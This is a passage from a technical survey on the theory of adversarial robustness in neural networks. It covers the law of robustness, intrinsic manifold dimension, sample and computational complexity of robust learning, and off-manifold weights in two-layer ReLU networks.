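Without label noise, a small network might fit every label with a smooth function, such as a threshold between two parallel patches. But Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3 per cent of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If that share of ±1 labels were flipped at random, σ² would be about 0.13, and a smooth, perfect fit would need about Nd/8 parameters instead of Nd. A network can avoid this requirement by not fitting the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would do this,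 and that experiments on adversarial training have confirmed the benefit of stopping early.

The magnitude of the parameters must also be at most polynomial in N and d. Otherwise, the digits of a single parameter could encode a choice among all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that violates the law by using enormous parameters and an elaborate activation function.

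They also show that the law is nearly the best possible. Let g be a smooth bump function that equals 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0 at distance 1. The function

f(x) = y₁ g(‖x − x₁‖) + … + y_N g(‖x − x_N‖)

has N(d + 1) parameters, which are the coordinates and labels of the examples. Random inputs in high dimension are almost always at least 1 apart, so the bumps do not disturb one another's centres, and f fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant. A new random input is also at least 1 from every training input, however, and f is 0 there. This function fits the training labels smoothly and has learned nothing about new inputs.

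Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models of neural networks. One becomes robust once it has about Nd parameters, but the other, which keeps its first layer random and trains only the last, never does.

### When the data lie on a manifold

The dimension enters the proof only through isoperimetry, so the bound depends on how strongly smooth functions concentrate on the data. A theorem of Gromov shows that data spread evenly over a k-dimensional manifold satisfy isoperimetry with k in place of d if the manifold's Ricci curvature is everywhere at least proportional to k. The k-dimensional unit sphere meets this condition because its Ricci curvature is k − 1. The law then gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(Nk/W), so a smooth fit needs about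 Nk parameters, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space.

Concentration is much weaker at this scale. For k = 20, Λ = 1 and c = 1, the bound on the probability of a deviation of 0.1 is above 1 and therefore uninformative, and the bound allows even a deviation of 1 with a probability of nearly one in ten thousand. The curvature condition is also strict. If two large regions meet only at a narrow neck, a gently sloping function can be near +1 on one and near −1 on the other. The law still covers some such cases, because it also applies to mixtures of a moderate number of pieces that each satisfy isoperimetry.

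The number of parameters needed depends on the manifold's size as well as its dimension. A function of the same steepness varies less on a smaller manifold, so a sphere of dimension k and radius r behaves like a sphere of radius 1 and dimension k/r². Bubeck and Sellke call this the effective dimension. In a dataset whose inputs have length 1, a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1 has an effective dimension of about 2,000. An estimate of k from the distances between neighbouring points does not account for the radius.

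The manifold version of the law gives a lower bound on the function's Lipschitz constant along the manifold. The Lipschitz constant over the whole input space is at least as large, so the bound applies there too. But Nk parameters might not be enough to keep the function smooth in the off-manifold directions that an attacker can use. If the manifold lies in a flat subspace of about k dimensions, a network can project every input onto the subspace, using about dk parameters, and then place the bumps there. Projection never lengthens a perturbation, so the function's Lipschitz constant over the whole input space is no larger than on the subspace. A strongly curved manifold has no such simple projection.

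### The estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments in which Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at roughly 2 × 10^5 parameters, and reached about 95 per cent at 3 × 10^6. The table compares these sizes with several versions of the requirement, taking Λ near 1 and omitting constant factors. The third row uses the intrinsic dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated with 20 neighbours, which are 13 for MNIST and 43 for ImageNet.

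| Quantity | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, N | 6 × 10^4 | 1.4 × 10^7 |
| N × number of pixel values | 4.7 × 10^7 | 2.1 × 10^12 |
| N × nearest-neighbour estimate of k | 7.8 × 10^5 | 6.0 × 10^8 |
| N × effective dimension, as Bubeck and Sellke judge it | 10^6 to 10^7 | 10^10 to 10^11 |
| Size of robustly trained networks at the time | 2 × 10^5 to 3 × 10^6 | 10^8 to 10^9 |

For MNIST they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a required parameter count close to the sizes of the networks that worked. For ImageNet they assumed a dimension roughly 100 times smaller than the number of pixel values, and suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were 10 to 1,000 times too small. That conclusion depends on the assumed dimension. With an effective dimension of k = 43, a network needs 6 × 10^8 parameters, and networks of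 the time already had that many.

The MNIST comparison cannot show that k is the right dimension rather than d, because the uncertainty in the constant is about as large as the ratio of d to k. For Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, the coin-flip calculation with 32-bit parameters gives a requirement of about 5 × 10^5 parameters, which is also within the range that worked.

The formally proved constants are even weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with every constant explicit, though without trying to make them small. Even for pure noise, a perfect fit and d = 784, the theorem rules out a Lipschitz constant of 1 on MNIST only for networks with at most about 45 parameters. It also needs many examples when a is small, with N at least 7.5 × 10^7 for a = 0.02 and 99 per cent confidence. The law describes how the required number of parameters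 grows with N and d, and the numbers in the table are extrapolated from that growth.

Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison highly speculative for other reasons too. The law relates training error to the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks. To connect the two, Bubeck and Sellke assume that a network with low robust test error also has low training error and a small Lipschitz constant. But a network can be robust near almost all images and still have a large Lipschitz constant, because the constant depends only on where the network is steepest, which may be elsewhere.

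### Low dimension makes noise harder to fit smoothly

Wu and colleagues removed the isoperimetry assumption and proved two bounds for any data in a ball of radius 1, under any norm. The first shows that networks with parameters of limited size have a Lipschitz constant of at least about a√(N/W). This bound is weaker because it lacks the factor √d, and it requires only about N parameters for a smooth fit to arbitrary data. Wu and colleagues conclude that Nd parameters may be unnecessary on general data, and note that in practice about 10^6 parameters, or 20 per image, are enough to fit CIFAR-10 robustly. The first bound does not prove that so few are enough.

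Their second bound holds for every function, with any number of parameters. The Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

a × N^(1/d).

The reason is that neighbours among N points in d dimensions may be only about N^(−1/d) apart, and their noisy labels often differ. The proof uses d only to count the balls that cover the space where the data lie, so the same argument gives N^(1/k) for data on a well-behaved k-dimensional manifold. Low dimension therefore has two opposite effects, shown here for N = 50,000.

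| Dimension | Parameters by the rule Nk | N^(1/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^5 | 224 |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10^5 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.7 |
| 3,072 | 1.5 × 10^8 | 1.004 |

In two dimensions the rule Nk gives a small parameter count, but no number of parameters can make a fit to the noise smooth. Wu and colleagues describe this as a curse of big data and a blessing of dimensionality, and suggest using fewer examples or adding coordinates to spread the data out. That advice makes sense only for a network that must fit the noise. A learner that averages the labels of neighbouring examples benefits from more examples and can remain smooth.

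*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects these bounds to robust test error. Let E be the ordinary training error. An attacker who moves inputs by at most δ can change the function's values by at most Λδ, so the robust squared error on the training set is at most (√E + Λδ)². On new data, the robust squared error is at least σ² because of the noise. With σ² = 0.25, E = 0.04 and Λδ = 0.1, the robust error is at most 0.09 in training and at least 0.25 on new data. The paper shows that such a gap again requires a Lipschitz constant of order N^(1/d). When the paper considers only functions with small robust error, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. The link to robust test error is limited because the lower bound σ² applies to every predictor, including the best possible one. It also doesn't estimate how often an attacker can turn a correct label into a wrong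 one.

### Classifiers, and networks with arbitrary weights

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier. Doubling the score doubles the constant without changing any label. von Berg and colleagues replace it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. For a finite family of classifiers, they let W be the logarithm of the family's size, which is proportional to the number of parameters after rounding. If a classifier's training error is at least a below the lowest true error in the family, its stability is less than the larger of

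(3K/a) × √(cW/(Nd)) and √((8c/d) × log(6K/a)),

where K is an unspecified constant. With W near N, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d, and raising it to order 1 takes about Nd parameters. An average distance is closer to robust accuracy than a worst-case slope is, though a classifier with a large average can still have many inputs near its boundary.

They read d as the intrinsic dimension when the data lie on a positively curved manifold, and ask whether the law fails in practice when that dimension is small. The formula shows that the law may instead stop constraining anything. With K = c = 1 and a = 0.1, the second term is 0.10 in dimension 3,072 but 1.28 in dimension 20. The inputs have length about 1, so a limit of 1.28 on the average distance excludes almost nothing.

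They trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99 per cent, and used attacks to estimate the distance to the boundary. The average distance increased with width and then levelled off. This agrees with the law, but the experiments did not vary the dimension of the image data, so they cannot distinguish Nd from Nk.

*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks, including ReLU networks. For Gaussian data or data spread evenly over a sphere, a network with m hidden units that fits the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least about a√(N/m), up to one logarithmic factor. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured this bound without the logarithm. Each hidden unit bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes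 cannot cancel, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can have only gentle bends. One can therefore rewrite the network with moderate weights, however large the original ones are, and apply the counting argument. In high enough dimension, 2N units achieve a Lipschitz constant below 5, so about one unit per example is the right number for a smooth fit.

Suppose the inputs lie on a k-dimensional sphere inside a flat subspace. Restricted to that subspace, the network is still a two-layer network with m units, so a smooth fit still needs about N units, whatever the value of k. Each unit in an ordinary two-layer network has d input weights, so the network needs about Nd parameters in total. Reducing the total to about Nk requires a different design, such as an extra first layer that projects the input onto the subspace once for all the units.

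### Mixtures of pieces with different dimensions

One of Peter's extensions of the law to more realistic data covers log-concave distributions, whose log-density is concave. Some, such as the two-sided exponential, have heavier tails than the Gaussian. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √(log d), and the theorem applies only if W times a logarithm is at most 61N. The theorem therefore shows that networks of about that size cannot fit the noise smoothly in high dimension, but it does not establish the full requirement of Nd. Peter uses an example whose dimension is exponentially large in N to prove that some such limit is necessary. The log-concave result requires data that fill all d dimensions, although the underlying theorem also applies to a curved space with its own effective dimension.

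Peter's result on mixtures is more relevant to the union of manifolds hypothesis. The original law used a single isoperimetry constant c for all the pieces, so the least concentrated piece set the bound. He replaces c with the average of the pieces' constants, weighted by how common each piece is, and the pieces need not overlap. If each piece concentrates according to its own dimension k, its constant is proportional to d/k, so averaging the constants amounts to averaging 1/k. A mixture with equal shares of data of dimensions 22 and 3 then has an effective dimension of 5.3, close to the pooled estimate of 5 that Brown and colleagues obtained for such a mixture.

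This average can understate what a complete fit needs, because a network can bring its overall training error below the noise level by fitting the noise on only one piece. If it fits the noise on both, the original law applies to the 22-dimensional piece separately. That piece has N/2 examples, so it alone requires about 11N parameters, twice as many as the averaged bound gives.

### Why Nk does not contradict the exponential bounds

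Fitting N training examples smoothly takes about Nk parameters, which is linear in k, whereas the bounds for robustly classifying unseen points are exponential in k. They differ because the first figure is for a fixed N and requires only a smooth fit to those N examples, even if the function is useless elsewhere, as the sum of bumps is. The exponential bounds apply to a network that must be correct at nearly every point of the manifold, under the hardest labelling.

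The two agree when there are enough examples to cover the manifold. The flat k-dimensional patch considered earlier has 5^k regions that could carry independent labels. With one example per region, N is 5^k, and the rule Nk gives k × 5^k parameters. For k = 25 that is about 7 × 10^18, which lies between the lower and upper estimates for the hardest labelling of this patch. With only 50,000 examples, the rule gives 1.25 million parameters, but nearly all the regions then contain no example. A network of that size can label those regions correctly only if their labels follow some pattern it has learned.

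Wu and colleagues also prove that, for any learning algorithm that returns a function with a bounded Lipschitz constant above 1/2, there is a distribution on which the algorithm needs exponentially many examples in the dimension d to predict unseen points well. On such a distribution, the number of examples N is already exponential in d before the law multiplies it by d.

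## How many examples and how much computation robust learning needs

A network of modest size may be able to represent a robust classifier, but a learner still has to find that classifier from examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows with the ambient dimension d. But theorems from 2026 show that if the family of classifiers includes a robust one, the two kinds of learning need about the same number of examples in the worst case over all data distributions.

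### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt and colleagues study a task with two equally common classes, each a spherical Gaussian. One is centred at θ and the other at −θ, where θ is a vector of length √d whose coordinates are about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). The learner does not know θ.

A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, to get a vector w, and labels each new input x by the sign of w·x. For an input of class +1, w·x averages ‖θ‖² = d. Most of its variation comes from the dot product of the noise in the example and the noise in the input, which has a standard deviation of σ²√d, a fixed fraction of d. For d = 3,072 and σ = 3.7, the average of w·x is nearly four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier mislabels about one input in ten thousand.

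An ℓ∞ attacker with radius δ can lower the score by δ times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. Noise makes these values about three times as large as those of θ's coordinates, so the attacker can lower the score by about 3δd. At δ = 1/4, this removes three quarters of the average score, and about 19 per cent of inputs become vulnerable. Averaging ten examples instead shrinks the noise in w by a factor of √10, and the attack almost never works. With N examples, the noise is σ/√N per coordinate and does little harm once δσ/√N is below a constant, so the learner needs about δ²σ² examples, which is of order δ²√d.

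No algorithm can do much better. Suppose the coordinates of θ are independent and standard normal. After N examples, the learner's best estimate of each coordinate is typically only about √N/σ in size, because the noise hides most of the signal. If all d estimates are smaller than δ, the attacker can use one fixed perturbation for each class to cancel the entire difference the learner has found between the classes, and the learner can only guess. This happens when N is below a constant times δ²√d / log d, and the expected robust error is then at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

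The factor √d is about 55 for d = 3,072, so the gap is far from exponential. The clouds fill all d dimensions. If only k coordinates varied and the rest were constant, the theorem would apply with k in place of d, and the factor would be √k, which is about 4.5 for k = 20.

The number of examples needed also depends on the data distribution and the type of learner, not only on the number of dimensions. In a second task, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One example again gives good ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need about δ²d examples to be robust, up to logarithmic factors. But a learner that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white, and Schmidt and colleagues found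 that adding a rounding layer brought robustness close to the best then known on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. On SVHN, where rounding has no such justification, ordinary accuracy levelled off with fewer training examples than robust accuracy did.

### A guarantee for every data distribution

Learning theory usually looks for guarantees that hold for every data distribution. Take a family of classifiers with VC dimension v, and suppose that some member has zero robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that

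N = C × (v + log(1/p)) / α

examples are enough to reach a robust error of at most α with probability at least 1 − p, where C is a universal constant. Ordinary learning needs the same number in the worst case, up to a constant factor. If no member of the family has zero robust error, α becomes the excess over the best member's robust error, and the denominator becomes α². The guarantee covers every possible set of perturbations, so the norm, the radius and the number of coordinates matter only through v. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently obtained the same bound for the case of zero robust error, slightly earlier and by a different method. The best previous bound could be exponential in v.

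Robust empirical risk minimisation, the obvious method, chooses the member of the family with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training approximates it. This method can fail no matter how many examples there are. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for one family of VC dimension 1, no learner that must return a member of the family can succeed.

Suppose a fixed rule assigns one perturbation to each image. Ordinary learning theory then implies that a classifier that correctly labels all perturbations of the N training images will be wrong on only about v/N of new images altered by this rule, up to a logarithmic factor. But an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the classifier. If each image has enormously many possible perturbations, the classifier may misclassify at least one perturbation of almost every new image, and which one depends on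 the training set. A majority vote among classifiers trained on different samples is much harder to attack, because a single perturbation has to fool at least half of them.

### Binomial bagging and the leave-one-out argument

Hanneke and Shaeiri's binomial bagging algorithm trains a robust risk minimiser on each of the 2^N subsets of the N training examples and labels an input by majority vote. This is the same as keeping each example with probability 1/2 and averaging over all outcomes.

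Hanneke and Shaeiri bound the error by leaving out each training example in turn, running the algorithm on the others, and checking whether some allowed perturbation of the left-out example makes the vote wrong. They prove that this happens for at most 60v examples in any training set that some member of the family fits robustly. A new example is statistically no different from a left-out one, so the expected robust error after training on N examples is at most 60v/(N + 1). For v = 10 and N = 60,000, this bound is 1 per cent.

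The proof works by counting subsets. Each of the q failures has an altered input zᵢ that the vote misclassifies. Half of all subsets leave out example i, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all 2^N classifiers are wrong at each zᵢ, and the average classifier is wrong on at least q/4 of the altered inputs. Therefore, at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong on q/5 or more of them.

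A family of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs, when q is at least v. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^N / (16(eq/v)^v) subsets. But a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ cannot have had example i in its training subset, since it would then withstand every allowed change to that example. All the subsets behind this pattern must leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(N − q/5) such subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

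2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × (eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be too large. For v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is already 4,096 and the right side is about 2,600.

Training 2^N classifiers is infeasible, but a random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote. The number of training runs needed depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the largest number of classifiers in the family whose labels can occur in every combination as the input varies. Montasser's method, which draws each training sample with replacement, needs a number of runs proportional to this dimension. The dual VC dimension equals v for flat boundaries and is polynomial in v for networks of threshold units, but for some families it is 2^(v+1) − 1. Montasser proved that with fewer runs than this, a learner can fail on such families however many examples it has,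 whereas three runs are enough in ordinary learning.

These results reduce robust learning to fitting a training set robustly. Adversarial training does this only approximately for neural networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.

### What the guarantee leaves out

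The guarantee is consistent with the example of the Gaussian clouds. Flat boundaries in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so for an error of 1 per cent the worst-case bound is of order 100d, or about 300,000 examples for d = 3,072. On the clouds, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs δ²√d, both far below this bound. The clouds are an unusually easy task for ordinary learning, and robustness can multiply the number of examples an easy task needs without exceeding the worst-case bound.

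A more important limitation is that the family must contain a robust classifier. The nudged grid behind the VC lower bound of Li and colleagues shows how many more examples this can require. Once an attacker has pushed every point back onto the plane, a learner can determine the right label at a grid position only if its training data include an example from that position. If the nudges are random, a learner with examples from N of the n positions has an expected robust error of at least (1 − N/n)/2. An expected error below 10 per cent therefore requires examples from more than 80 per cent of the positions, whose number is exponential in the dimension. This is consistent with the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, because the family of flat boundaries contains no robust classifier for these data, and a family that contains one for every pattern of nudges has a VC dimension of at least n.

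Low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of examples in the guarantee, but that number is still exponential in the intrinsic dimension k, because a family that can fit every labelling of the 5^k cubes in a k-dimensional patch has a VC dimension of at least 5^k. If a small network is known to be robust, the guarantee improves, but perhaps not enough to be useful. The VC dimension of ReLU networks is roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers. For ten layers and a million parameters that is about 10^7, and guaranteeing an error of 1 per cent would then take about 10^9 examples.

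Ordinary networks often generalise from far fewer examples than they have parameters. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, give one explanation for two-layer networks. They show that the number of examples needed depends on W₀, the smallest width at which such a network can express the labels with a given margin. For a fixed input dimension, order W₀² examples are enough, even if the trained network is much wider. For some distributions, every network that minimises the training loss on fewer than about W₀ examples has poor accuracy.

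Both bounds are for ordinary accuracy. A robust classifier may need a much larger W₀, and the number of examples would probably rise with it. On robustness, Yu and colleagues show only that a network that minimises the ordinary training loss may have low robust accuracy if fitting the training set robustly is much harder than just fitting it.

### How densely to sample a manifold

A VC bound does not depend on where the data lie. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead ask how closely spaced the training examples on a manifold must be. Suppose every data point lies within η of a training example of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier is then robust at radius δ if η is at most 2(ε − δ), the same condition that the nearest-neighbour network needs. They model adversarial training as a learner that is guaranteed to be correct only within a distance ε of each training example. This learner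 needs η to be at most ε − δ, which is half as large, and halving the spacing on a k-dimensional manifold takes about 2^k times as many examples.

They show that the gap can be real, using two parallel flat patches and ℓ2 perturbations. Let ε = 1, so that the patches are 2 apart. If an attacker lifts a point by δ towards the other patch, and the nearest training example is η away along the patch, the altered point is √(δ² + η²) from that example. It is within the example's ball of radius 1 if η is at most √(1 − δ²). Nearest-neighbour classification only requires the example to be closer than the other patch, which is 2 − δ away, so η can be as large as 2√(1 − δ). The ball-based learner therefore needs about

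2^k / (1 + δ)^(k/2)

times as many examples, and this ratio is never less than 2^(k/2). For k = 20 and δ = 0.3 it is about 76,000.

The balls do even worse if their radius is only δ, the radius of the attack. They then leave gaps near the tube's outer edge, and in high codimension nearly all of the tube's volume is close to the edge. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the balls around N training examples fill at most a share of about

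(2π/(d − k))^(k/2) × N δ^k / Vol(M)

of the tube, where Vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and δ is no larger than its reach. For a flat 20-dimensional patch of side 1 in 3,072 dimensions, with δ = 1.74 and 50,000 examples, the share is at most about 4 × 10^−18. The number of balls needed to fill the tube grows like d^(k/2). Even for k = 2, about 50 balls of radius 1 cover a patch of side 10, but its tube of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions needs at least 49,000, wherever their centres are.

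These results apply to a learner that may assign any label outside the balls. A trained network usually extends its labels beyond the balls in some regular way, so the share of the tube they cover does not predict its robust accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels the whole tube correctly using only examples on the manifold. The dependence on codimension therefore comes from how the learner extends its labels, and adding data is not the only way to improve robustness.

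Real training examples are random, so they leave some gaps. CIFAR-10 suggests an ℓ∞ half-separation ε of 0.1 and an attack radius of 8/255. Suppose the data lie in a flat k-dimensional patch of side 1, aligned with the coordinate axes. The condition on η allows a spacing of up to 0.137, so we can divide the patch into 8^k cubes of side 1/8. No cube can contain both classes, because the classes are at least 0.2 apart. If a new image's cube contains a training example, a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands every attack on that image within the attack radius.

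If the data are spread evenly over the cubes, a fraction of about exp(−N/8^k) of new images fall in cubes that contain none of the N examples. A robust error of 5 per cent then takes about 3 × 8^k examples, which is about 100,000 for k = 5, 3 × 10^9 for k = 10 and 10^23 for k = 25. However unevenly the data are spread, about 7.4 × 8^k examples are enough to bring the average error down to 5 per cent. These numbers do not depend on the ambient dimension, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and most estimates of its intrinsic dimension are well above 5. A learner with so few images has to use some regularity in the labels that the nearest-neighbour rule does not use.

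### Predicting smooth functions under attack

One such regularity is smoothness. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, worked out how much an attacker adds to the error of estimating a smooth function f. The learner sees noisy values of f at N random points in the d-dimensional unit cube. An attacker then moves a new input x by at most δ in ℓ2, and the learner must predict f(x) from the altered input. If f has smoothness β, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is of order

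δ^(2 min(1, β)) + N^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The first term is the square of how much f can change within a distance δ, and more examples cannot reduce it. The second term is the error of ordinary regression without an attacker. An attacker therefore adds a fixed amount to the error but does not slow down learning, which fits the result of Hanneke and Shaeiri.

For β = 1, the attack raises the order of the error only if δ is larger than N^(−1/(2 + d)). With 50,000 examples, this threshold is 0.067 for d = 2, 0.61 for d = 20 and 0.996 for d = 3,072. In high dimensions, the attack makes little difference because the error without it is already large.

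Peng and Yang also construct a method that achieves the optimal rate. It divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial to the examples near each cell's centre, using a neighbourhood at least about as wide as δ. A method with good ordinary accuracy may not be robust, because it could be badly wrong at a finite set of points without affecting the average error. If every input is within δ of one of these points, the attacker can always move the input there.

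The theorem assumes that the data density is bounded away from zero throughout the cube and that the attacker stays inside the cube, so it does not cover data on a curved manifold. If the data lie on a flat patch where only k coordinates vary, the learner can discard the constant coordinates, and the theorem applies with k in place of d.

### Labels that depend on a few directions

Inputs can fill all d dimensions while their labels depend on only a few. In a multi-index model, the average label is a function of k projections of the input, u₁·x, …, u_k·x, where k is much smaller than d. For ℓ2 perturbations and squared error, *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) showed that requiring robustness adds little to the number of examples needed to learn such a model. The result assumes that the rest of the input is statistically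 independent of the label and of these k projections.

The main step is to replace any predictor's output with its average over all values of the irrelevant directions. The averaged predictor ignores those directions, so an attacker gains nothing by moving along them, and its robust error is no larger than the original's. The k directions that are best for ordinary prediction are therefore also best for robust prediction.

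This suggests training a two-layer network in two stages. Ordinary training of the first layer finds the k directions, and adversarial training then adjusts only the output layer. The number of examples for the second stage does not depend on d. That number can be exponential in k, but it is not if the goal is only to match the best polynomial of a fixed degree. For Gaussian inputs and a polynomial target, the two stages together take on the order of d examples when k = 1, and on the order of d² for larger k under an extra condition on the target. In both cases most of the examples go into finding the directions, which ordinary learning also requires. In experiments with d = 100, adversarially training the whole network from a random start gave clearly worse robust error than starting from the right direction.

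The labels of the Gaussian clouds also depend on a single direction, θ, but robustness there takes more examples. With d = 3,072 and σ = 3.7, the vector w from a single example is about 75 degrees away from θ. That is close enough to separate two distant clouds, so ordinary learning doesn't need an accurate estimate of θ. Robust learning needs a much better estimate because an ℓ∞ attack of radius δ can have an ℓ2 length of δ√d. In the multi-index results, the ℓ2 radius stays constant as d grows, and ordinary learning already requires an accurate estimate of the directions.

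The independence assumption is also strong. In photographs, the background often varies with the object, so the directions that determine the label are probably not independent of the rest. But Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues do not need the relevant directions to be robust, because adversarial training of the output layer can select among them.

### Why bounded curvature is not enough

A bound on the number of examples does not limit the time needed to find a good classifier. Kiani and colleagues studied which kinds of manifold allow a small ReLU network to be learned in a reasonable time. Their theorems are about ordinary learning, with no attacker, where the learner has to approximate the real-valued outputs of an unknown network.

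Their hardness result applies to algorithms that use statistical queries. Such an algorithm chooses a function g(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of g over the data, to within a tolerance t. It can use each answer to choose the next function, but it has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each step depends on an average over many examples.

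The hard data lie on the winding curve described earlier, with k = 1. The curve is based on a Gray code, which orders all strings of b binary digits so that each string differs from the next in one digit. For b = 2, the order is 00, 01, 11, 10. If the strings are the corners of a b-dimensional cube, a curve can follow this order along the cube's edges, rounding each turn, and pass close to all 2^b corners. A random point on the curve then gives an almost random string of b digits.

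The unknown network computes a parity function, which is 1 if a secret subset of the digits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, even if their subsets differ by a single digit, so a nearly right guess matches the network no more often than any other wrong guess. Each query can therefore rule out only a few of the 2^b possible subsets. Kiani and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm needs at least about t² × 2^(d^s) queries, for some positive s.

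The result holds even for curves that bend gently, with a reach that grows like d^a for any a below 1/2. A larger reach leaves room for fewer turns, so the curve visits about 2^(d^(1 − 2a)) corner regions. Kiani and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, the same class of networks is hard for every efficient algorithm to learn, including those that don't use statistical queries.

The obstacle is computation, not a shortage of data. Parity functions of b digits have VC dimension b, so a number of examples proportional to b is enough to determine the secret subset. If the labels are exact parities, an algorithm that sees the individual examples can find the subset quickly by solving linear equations, but gradient descent has no such shortcut. In experiments on a curve with a reach of 0.5, networks larger than the target learned the labels only when d was small, even with fresh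 examples at every step. On a 10-dimensional sphere, 1,000 examples gave low test error at every ambient dimension tested.

The sphere differs from the curve in volume, because the curve is exponentially long. If k is fixed and the volume grows at most polynomially with d, then under mild conditions on the density, polynomially many random examples come close to nearly every point of the manifold. The learner can then copy the value of the nearest example, because a network of fixed depth with moderate weights has a Lipschitz constant that is at most polynomial in d. A positive lower bound on the Ricci curvature keeps the volume small enough by limiting the manifold's diameter. A reach that grows faster than √d is also sufficient. The manifold may have several separate pieces, as long as their number is at most polynomial in d.

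The number of examples needed can be impossibly large even when it grows only polynomially in d, because k appears in the exponent. With a Lipschitz constant of Λ and a permitted error of e, the learner needs on the order of (Λ/e)^k examples for a manifold of moderate volume. For Λ = 100, e = 0.1 and k = 20, that is 10^60 examples.

The hardness result extends to robust learning because robust error is never smaller than ordinary error. Low intrinsic dimension and bounded curvature therefore cannot guarantee that gradient descent finds a robust network. The result for bounded volume also extends to robust learning if the classes are separated. Once nearly every data point has a random example of its own class within 2(ε − δ), the nearest-neighbour classifier is robust to attacks in every direction at nearly every point. This again takes a number of examples exponential in k.

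Even when ordinary learning is efficient, robust learning may not be. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed tasks in which a linear classifier is easy to find and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but statistical-query algorithms need exponentially many queries to find a robust one. Their data do not lie on a low-dimensional manifold of bounded volume, so their result does not establish how hard robust training is for images. Kiani and colleagues suspect that image data, whose estimated dimension varies between classes, fall between their tractable and hard cases. In that middle range, even ordinary learning remains an open problem.

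## What trained networks do on and off a known manifold

Hardness results describe the worst case. Researchers have also trained networks on artificial data where the manifold is known exactly and a robust classifier is often obvious, such as a flat boundary midway between two parallel planes. Even there, ordinary training often fails to find a robust classifier. One of the two main explanations is that the network makes rare errors on the manifold itself, and in high dimensions most data points lie close to such an error. The other is that the network is correct on the manifold, but its decision boundary passes very close to it in directions that the training data do not cover.

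### Weights that keep their random starting values

Suppose a ReLU network is trained on inputs with two coordinates, the second of which is always 0. Each first-layer unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), starting from random weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so training changes w₁ but leaves w₂ at its random initial value. w₂ has no effect on the score for training data, but it can let an attacker change the score by changing x₂.

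*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extended this to any number of dimensions. The data lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, whose weights start as independent normal random variables with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Training adjusts only these weights, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. Every update to a unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the data subspace. The component of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its starting value.

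These leftover weights make the score steep in the off-manifold directions. If A of the m units are active at a data point, meaning that their input is not negative, then the off-manifold slope there is at least

√( A(d − k) / (2md) )

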